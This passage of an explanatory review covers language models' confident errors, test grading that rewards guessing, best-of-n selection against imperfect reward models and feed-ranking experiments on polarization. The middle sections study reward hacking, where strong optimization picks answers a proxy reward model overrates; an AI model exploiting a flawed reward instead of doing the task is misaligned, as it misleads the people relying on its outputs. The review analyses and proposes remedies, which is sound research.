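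The test is so small that a few questions can affect the comparison between conditions. If every model changed from wrong to right on one question, average accuracy would rise by half a point, so the gain from agentic retrieval equals about four questions. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy, 70.5–81.4% with standard retrieval and 72.6–83.3% with agentic retrieval, mostly overlap. Because both conditions used the same questions, the comparison is more precise than this overlap suggests, but the researchers did not formally test the difference.

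The labels are uncertain too. A second radiologist, working independently, agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8% of the time. The second was stricter, labelling 69% of the options high-risk compared with the first's 33%, and gave that label to 269 of the 289 options the first had labelled high-risk. The high-risk error rates would probably be higher with the second set of labels.

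The format also differs from ordinary use. The models had to reply with a letter and couldn't say they were unsure, whereas a chatbot writing freely might hedge or ask for more information. None of the questions included an image, and the researchers did not test the leading proprietary models. A hospital therefore can't use the percentages to work out how often its own system would make a confident error.

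### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. Simhi and colleagues instead looked for cases where a model can produce the right answer but still gives a wrong one with high certainty.

The researchers first tested whether language models knew the answers to questions in two large sets of trivia and search queries. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable response and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted an answer as known if all six responses matched the official one. The models knew about two-thirds of the answers in one set and one-third in the other.

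The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions, some of which were ordinary requests for help and others instructions to be accurate. The models now got roughly 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

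Simhi and colleagues measured the models' confidence in these errors using the first token's probability, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

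That range is a share of the errors on known questions, not of all answers. With everyday introductions, the three base models (which had not yet been trained to follow instructions) got about 4% to 11% of known questions wrong. Confident errors would therefore make up between about 0.3% and 5% of known questions, a small tail that readers could easily miss if they saw only an overall accuracy figure.

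Six correct responses are limited evidence of knowledge. A model that was wrong 10% of the time would pass the test 53% of the time. The test prompts also included three worked examples, while the later prompts included only one, so the change in format may have caused some of the errors.

Simhi and colleagues checked their classification by adjusting the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions but only 5–7% on questions the models had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that the models had stored some of the answers, although the adjustment left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

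The confident errors also recurred across prompt types more often than chance would explain. On the search queries, their overlap between pairs of prompt types averaged 13–41%, depending on the model and measure, compared with 4–14% for randomly chosen errors. Methods that filter out uncertain answers worked well on errors in general but much less well on confident errors.

An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found the same kind of error with a prompt written in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project. About 20% of the errors by Mistral's base model had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Both studies used models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters, so their percentages may not apply to today's much larger models.

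### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Many wrong answers come from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training and tests encourage models to guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

A language model's errors can begin in pretraining, when it learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

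Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that answer. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, but its expected score is 70 if it guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could rank "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contained invented facts.

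They propose that tests state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the guessing model's expected score falls to 40 while the cautious model still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to use this rule, because a few specialised tests of hallucination would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

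One objection is that the paper shows what the tests reward but not how much of the problem they cause. It reports no experiment in which changing the grading led models to guess less. It does reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the argument, but other parts of the later training could have had the same effect.

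A confidence target is also less effective when the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. The model with 50 answers at 99% confidence and 60% accuracy would still give all of them at a target of 90%. Each wrong answer would then lose 9 points, so the 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones would score −150 in total, compared with 30 under ordinary grading. The new rule would make the tail visible in the average score and give developers a reason to fix it, but it would not help the model identify which answers to withhold.

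Permission to say "I don't know" might not help with the errors that Simhi and colleagues found, because a model that answers "Arctic fox" with high certainty is not guessing in the sense that Kalai and colleagues describe.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so a long biography with one false date counts as an error just like one that is entirely invented. They dispute the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

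### How often models guess

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, launched in November 2025, measures both factual knowledge and the tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis used an AI agent to write the test's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

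Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Even the lowest rates on an older version of the firm's leaderboard were 17% and 22%, for two versions of Grok 4.20, and 25%, for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but not one of the three lowest hallucination rates.

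A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on another version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while another answers 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 1% of the rest. The first gives 240 wrong answers and the second gives 9, but the first also gives six times as many right answers.

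The test's overall index combines the two. According to Artificial Analysis, it adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the first model scores 36 and the second about 9. The index gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a hospital that is more concerned about wrong answers might still prefer the second model.

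The hallucination rate also doesn't measure a model's confidence, only whether it answered. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an older model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. AA-Omniscience would count each of those as a hallucination, just as it would count an error that a model repeated in all 20 samples. Asking the question several times would show that the model was guessing the birthday, but it wouldn't reveal the repeated error.

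## Picking the answer a reward model scores highest

Asking a language model the same question several times can produce a better answer if there is a good way to choose among the replies. Developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores each answer for quality. Generating more answers raises the top score, but it also raises the chance that the top answer ranked first because of a scoring error.

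### How best-of-n selection works

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. It then gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores corresponds to a probability that the higher-scoring answer is better, so a lead of 1 point means a probability of about 73%.

Developers can use these scores to train a language model to write higher-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also use best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the top score.

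Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt and picks the one the reward model scores highest, so it depends mostly on the upper tail of the reward model's scores for all the answers the language model might give. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is at the 94th percentile on average, and the highest-scoring of 64 has a 47% chance of being above the 99th.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that links this tail to the results of selection. Let Q(u) be the average true value of the answers at score percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1 and true value is whatever the developer really wants, such as a program that works. The average true value of the winner is then:

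V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du

The term n u^(n−1) is the probability density of the highest-scoring answer's percentile, and it concentrates near 1 as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that drawing more answers can make the result worse only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an answer scores 4, how good is it likely to be?

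The true value and the error have the same distribution, so swapping them would leave everything about the score unchanged. Given a score of 4, they must therefore have the same expected size. They add up to 4, so the expected true value is 2 and the expected error is also 2. For other variances, the rule is:

expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

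If the error had three times the variance of the true value, an answer scored 4 would have an expected true value of 1.

The errors average zero over all answers but are positive on average for the highest-scoring ones, because a large positive error makes an answer more likely to score highest. The table shows the averages for the highest-scoring answer when the variances are equal.

| Answers drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect scorer |
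|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Selection helps at every n in this example, but half of the winning score is error, so it would be a mistake to take the score at face value. This overestimation, called the optimiser's curse, arises whenever someone picks the top of a list of noisy estimates, including when a social media feed ranks posts by predicted engagement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits the idea to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006).

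The same paper shows that accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias. Suppose a change makes a system worse by 1 point, and the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the test overstates the change's effect by 1.53 points on average, so a harmful change appears to bring a gain of about half a point.

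A model can have a low average error and still be wrong about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that fits past data as closely as one likes, but whose top-ranked treatment has no benefit. Nearly all of the model's error is in its highest predictions.

### When the error has a heavier tail

With normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. This can fail if extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. In the next table, the true value is still normal with a variance of 1. The heavy-tailed error also has a variance of 1 but follows a rescaled Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

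| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At a score of 2, the scorer with heavy-tailed errors is more reliable than the one with normal errors, because most of its errors are small. At a score of 10, however, it is nearly useless. When the true value and the error are both normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because two moderately rare values together are more likely than one extreme value. When the error is heavy-tailed, a single huge error is far more likely than any other explanation, so the score is weak evidence of the answer's true value.

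Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the expected true value of answers scoring above a threshold t falls back to the average for all answers as t rises, under these conditions:

- The true value and the error are independent.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible for it.
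- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p above 1, t^p × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) must shrink to zero.

They also prove that, in the opposite case, the expected true value rises without limit if the error is independent, its tail shrinks fast enough (as a bell curve's does), and the true value has no upper limit.

Many true values are bounded, such as whether a program passes its tests. For these, Gui and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are independent and normal, the expected true value of the answer best-of-n picks approaches the best possible value as n grows. If the errors have exponential tails, it levels off above the average for unselected answers. If the tails are heavier, as in a Student t distribution, it returns to that average, so some finite n is best if any amount of selection helps.

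Best-of-n can fail even with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. If the errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst answers, the highest scores go mainly to bad answers, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one simulation where this kind of error caused a failure, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### The gold-standard experiments of 2022

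Researchers had often seen answers get worse when they pushed too hard for a high reward, but had rarely measured the effect because doing so takes so many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked how the gold-standard model scored them.

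They plotted the results against the distance between the selected answers and the original model's answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier selection makes each chosen answer. For best-of-n, an answer at percentile u becomes n u^(n−1) times as likely. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the distance is:

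KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This grows slowly, from 1.4 for 10 answers to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this distance, the gold-standard score followed the curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and R is the gain over a single random answer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because d grows slowly with n, the gain declines slowly after the peak. If the peak came at 100 answers, the gain would reach zero only at about 5 million.

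Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave better results and less decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance.

Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because the gold-standard score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues thought the main cause was that strong selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra length stopped helping.

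The gold-standard scorer is also a model, and the experiment doesn't measure how far its scores are from what people want. The two reward models may share errors that a person would notice, and the experiment would then understate the problem.

### Why a penalty on distance need not help

In RLHF, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original model. They hope that keeping the model close to the original will stop it from drifting towards answers that the reward model badly overrates. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't guarantee this when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a model can then gain a huge average reward while diverging very little from the original.

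Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ when t is large, so that one answer in a billion has a reward above 1,000. If training makes the model give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before, its average reward rises by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.15, less than the 0.19 that results from keeping the better of two answers. If the model instead gave answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, its average reward would also rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be about 0.0003. If these high rewards come from errors in the reward model, the average true value of the answers hardly changes, since nearly all of them are the same as before.

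The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty is more likely to end up far from the original model. They also point out that capping the reward avoids the problem, though a cap can cause other harm. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of a very large loss.

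Two open reward models were tested for heavy tails. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave text written by a language model scores that were close to a bell curve. On random text, the evidence about its tail was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the model a distance of about 13 and raised its average reward by only about 0.02.

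These results suggest that heavy tails did not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, unless OpenAI's reward models were different. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true values were not independent. They give an example in which the errors are normally distributed but affect only answers with true values between −1 and 1, so nearly all the extreme scores go to these mediocre answers.

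Best-of-n is less exposed than RLHF to one-in-a-billion rewards, because 1,000 draws will almost never include one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n's average reward grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how fast the winning score can grow on average, but does not ensure that the chosen answer's true value keeps rising.

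### Later tests of best-of-n

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-standard experiment with a 70-billion-parameter scorer and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true gain each proxy reached at any n. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, each extra comparison raises the peak by less than the one before.

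Gui and colleagues used tasks where a computer can check the answer, so they did not need a gold-standard model. They compared 13 reward models on five sets of problems covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with 32 answers to each problem. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and problem set, the four highest-scoring answers were right at least as often as the average answer.

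The other six combinations were all in programming. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, the share declined from the start and fell by 8 to 17 points. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so even a large reward model can have this problem. The answers and scores came from a benchmark released in 2024, so newer reward models may do better.

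In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B picked the highest-scoring of n answers. When the reward model was given both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and then hardly changed. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the researchers kept the conversation's format and masked only the question, so the unusual format may have caused much of the drop.

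### Does accuracy on pairs predict the top scores?

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it prefers the better answer in a test set. In principle, this measure can miss serious errors among the highest-scoring answers. Imagine a reward model that ranks 1,000 answers perfectly, except that it puts the ten worst first. It would still order 98% of pairs correctly, but best-of-10 would return one of the ten worst answers 10% of the time, and best-of-100 would do so 63% of the time.

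In practice, a reward model's accuracy has been a fairly good guide to how well it selects answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking the one correct answer out of four. They then used each model for best-of-16 selection on seven other tests. The correlation between the two sets of average scores was 0.87.

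Gui and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with a measure of the tail. They split each combination's problems in half, used one half to choose a limit on n, and checked on the other half whether the limit helped. It clearly did in only 9 of 130 cases. Both measures predicted where it would help. Given one case where the limit helped and one where it didn't, the tail measure put them in the right order 98% of the time and ranking accuracy 97%. With so few positive cases, the difference could easily be chance. The tail measure's main advantage is that it also indicates the values of n at which trouble will start.

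Accuracy is less reliable for choosing between similar reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of RLHF, but models of similar accuracy could give quite different results.

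For best-of-n, Wen and colleagues got better predictions from test pairs that compared a middling answer with a poor one than from pairs with higher-ranked answers. For RLHF, which they expected to push answers further up the ranking, pairs that compared a very good answer with a middling one worked better.

Accuracy also seems to be a weaker guide when people disagree about what makes an answer good. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on individual users' preferences. Rankings from two older benchmarks had a correlation of 0.09 with best-of-n results, while rankings from the paper's own benchmark had a correlation of 0.26.

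*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is the best possible one for best-of-n. It also shows that such a model can be worse for RLHF than a less accurate one. Malik and colleagues found that a high benchmark score did not guarantee good RLHF results, particularly when the reward model and the language model were built from different base models.

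Most of this evidence comes from small values of n, so it provides little information about the far tail. A fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 answers has at most a 0.3% chance of affecting the highest-scoring of 32 answers, but a 63% chance of affecting the highest-scoring of 10,000. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

### Selecting less aggressively

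The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under their assumptions, the average true value has at most one turning point as n grows. They call this the "inevitability of reward hacking", but the theorem also allows the true value to keep rising. The result still makes the best n easier to find, because there is no second peak to look for.

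They also studied softer kinds of selection. In soft best-of-n, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^(λ × score). A λ of zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson instead varies the number of answers at random from prompt to prompt. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting for either method, or for ordinary best-of-n, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

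In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and quality in the top 5% of scores. Soft selection then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. This shows that the method works, but because they had planted the error where best-of-n would find it, the test doesn't show how often the method is needed. They also trained small proxies on noisy labels. With some of these, true reward peaked and then fell, and soft selection kept it at the peak. When a proxy's scores ran against the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the scores and chose at random.

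Limiting n, the number of answers drawn, may work as well as soft selection. Compared with always drawing 32 answers, the limits that Gui and colleagues chose raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average over the 65 combinations, and a form of soft selection raised it by 0.7. On the six programming combinations with bad tails, both methods raised accuracy by about 9 points.

HedgeTune and these limits both need a sample of answers whose true value is known. Some newer methods are meant to work without one. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt and adjusts how cautiously it selects an answer. Gui and colleagues did not have the data to test that method, but a simple measure of the spread of the top scores predicted failures no better than chance. A long upper tail could come from a few excellent answers or from a few large errors, and it may not be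 possible to tell which from the scores alone.

Combining several reward models is another option, since they may not all overrate the same answer. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic form of best-of-n, cites evidence that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs worst-case problems where best-of-n's shortfall grows with the reward model's typical error multiplied by the square root of n. On those problems, quadrupling the number of answers would cancel the benefit of halving that error.

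## What social media ranking puts at the top of the feed

A social media feed also shows people the items that a model scores highest. The score usually predicts engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts. As with best-of-n selection, some posts rank highest because the model overestimated their engagement. But even perfect predictions would leave a problem, because people also react to posts they would rather not have seen.

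### How a feed ranks posts

X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, published much of its ranking code in March of that year. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it worked. Each time a user loaded the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model narrowed the pool, and a neural network then predicted how likely the user was to react to each remaining post in various ways. The post's score was a weighted sum of these predictions:

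S = Σ w_k × p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k, and w_k is its weight. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A 2% chance of a reply therefore added 0.27 to a post's score, more than the 0.25 from a 50% chance of a like. In January 2026 X released new code that still adds up weighted predictions, and in August it published new weights, with a reply cut to 5.

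The relevant tail is the top of the score distribution for one user at one moment. The first ten posts in the feed are less than 1% of the original candidates.

Li and Gao argue that adding the predictions together helps low-credibility posts, meaning those that link to unreliable sources, because a high chance of likes can make up for a low chance of replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement with low-credibility posts and 46% with high-credibility ones. In a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election, changing the weights on the predictions did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts that were unlikely to get replies or quotes worked better and did not reduce total engagement. Li and Gao treat replies as thoughtful because they take effort, but replies can also be insults,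 so this remedy might reward posts that start arguments.

### Giving more weight to the first positions

More readers see the top of a feed than the posts further down, so a measure of what the feed shows people should give more weight to the top. For example, if 80% of readers go on from each post to the next, only 13% reach the tenth.

Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, is a standard measure of this kind from research on search engines. It divides the value of each item by a number that grows with its position:

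DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1)

Here g_i is the value of the item at position i. The weight is 1 at the first position, 0.63 at the second, 0.5 at the third and 0.29 at the tenth.

Suppose two feeds contain the same ten posts, and the only harmful post comes first in one feed and last in the other. In the table, each harmless post has a value of 1 when calculating the DCG, and the harmful post has a value of 1 when calculating the discounted harm.

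| Measure | Harmful post first | Harmful post tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are harmful | 10% | 10% |
| DCG of the harmless posts | 3.54 | 4.25 |
| Discounted harm, with DCG's weights | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Discounted harm, if 80% of readers continue after each post | 1.00 | 0.13 |

A plain average gives both feeds the same score. The measures in the last two rows both score the second feed higher, but by different amounts. DCG's logarithm is a convention that may not match how people read a particular feed. A platform could instead weight each position using its own records of how many users saw it.

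### An audit of Twitter's first ten tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the top of Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed. *PNAS Nexus* published the audit in 2025.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, their own emotions, the tweet's politics and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some people took part more than once, so there were 1,730 pairs of timelines.

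The algorithm selected angrier tweets. Authors expressed at least slight anger in 26% of tweets in the ranked timelines and 18% in the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the figures were 62% and 52%. The algorithm did not choose noticeably more political tweets, so the difference came mainly from which ones it chose.

The ranking algorithm also selected more tweets that were hostile to the author's political opponents. These made up 11.6% of the average ranked timeline and 8.5% of the average chronological one, or about one extra hostile tweet for every three timelines of ten tweets. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, based on how much chronological timelines varied between users. The difference in authors' anger was 0.47 standard deviations.

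Readers felt worse about the other side after 38% of the political tweets in the ranked timelines and 34% of those in the chronological ones. Most political tweets in both types of timeline didn't change how readers felt about the other side. The ranked timelines also made people slightly happier overall, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Users did not want to see 22% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 16% of those in the chronological timelines. Across all tweets, they wanted to see 65% of those in the ranked timelines and 63% of those in the chronological ones, so the overall figures alone would suggest that the algorithm served users slightly better.

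Participants' politics may have affected how they judged the tweets, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label them. Its labels showed the same pattern of anger and hostility. But the participants were not typical of Twitter users. About 77% leaned left, and just over half were under 35.

Milli and colleagues used plain averages over the first ten tweets, but weighting by position would probably have changed little. They found no significant differences between higher and lower positions, and the highest-ranked tweets appeared, if anything, slightly less negative. The results were similar when they counted only the first five tweets. They did not ask about tweets further down, so the audit doesn't show whether hostility was concentrated at the top or continued throughout the ranking.

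### Ranking by what users say they want

The researchers then simulated a different feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 the person had rated. They broke ties at random in one version and in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents in another.

| Timeline | Hostile tweets | Author's anger (0 to 4) | Feeling about the other side (−2 to 2) |
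|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 8.5% | 0.35 | −0.11 |
| Twitter's ranking | 11.6% | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Stated preference | 9.3% | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Stated preference, ties broken against hostility | 5.4% | 0.34 | −0.10 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra hostility, mainly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side remained about as common as under Twitter's ranking. Readers' feelings about the other side did not improve significantly compared with that ranking either. A platform that adopted this method might make its feed more pleasant but more one-sided.

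When tweets had the same rating, the researchers ranked the less hostile ones higher. This cut hostile tweets to below their level in the chronological feed and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The only ratings were yes, indifferent and no, so many tweets tied, and the researchers could choose among them without overriding anyone's preference.

Both simulations used a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. With thousands to choose from, a platform might find polite posts from political opponents that users would like to see. It would also have to predict users' preferences for unrated posts, which would introduce errors that the simulations avoided.

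### What happens when researchers change the feed

The audit measured exposure and immediate reactions, so it can show that a ranking selects hostile posts and that people dislike their opponents more just after reading those posts. Researchers have to assign people to different feeds at random and survey them later to find out whether the ranking changes their attitudes.

Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, point out that experiments on feed ranking usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Some researchers now work without it by using a browser extension that rearranges the feed on the participant's own computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election, and *Science* published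 the results in 2025.

A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about 11% of participants' feeds. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

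Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The true effects could therefore be very small or about twice as large. Participants who saw fewer posts also reported about 5 points less anger, out of 100, in short surveys inside the feed. There was no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

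*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months. Some moved constructive posts up, and others replaced political posts or added news from reliable sources. Together they reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. An index of polarization that included this gap fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The two most effective rankings reduced the index by 0.042 and 0.044. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news.

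The experiment had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones, which may have made the effects smaller.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 X users in 2023 to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The experiment changed which feed people used rather than rearranging individual posts. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off significantly affected hostility between parties.

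| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer polarizing posts | 727 | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More polarizing posts | 529 | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | 1,206 | Not significant |
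| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 3,759 | Not significant |

The audit and the null result are compatible. In the audit, Twitter's ranking added about 3 hostile tweets per 100, while Piccardi and colleagues removed about 10 polarizing posts per 100. The definitions of "hostile" and "polarizing" differ, but the Piccardi experiment probably changed people's feeds far more than switching the ranking off would have. The size of the change can't fully explain the different results, though, because adding only about 11 polarizing posts a day had roughly as large an effect as removing nearly all of them.

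Gauthier and colleagues did find effects on other political opinions. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely than people who stayed on the chronological feed to have a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect. The researchers attribute this difference to people following new accounts while using the ranked feed and continuing to follow them afterwards.

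That explanation may account for the result of an earlier study, which switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and found no effect on political attitudes. If the effects of ranking persist, switching it off may not reveal them. The two studies also covered different platforms, years and algorithms, so they may have measured different things.

### Fair exposure for authors

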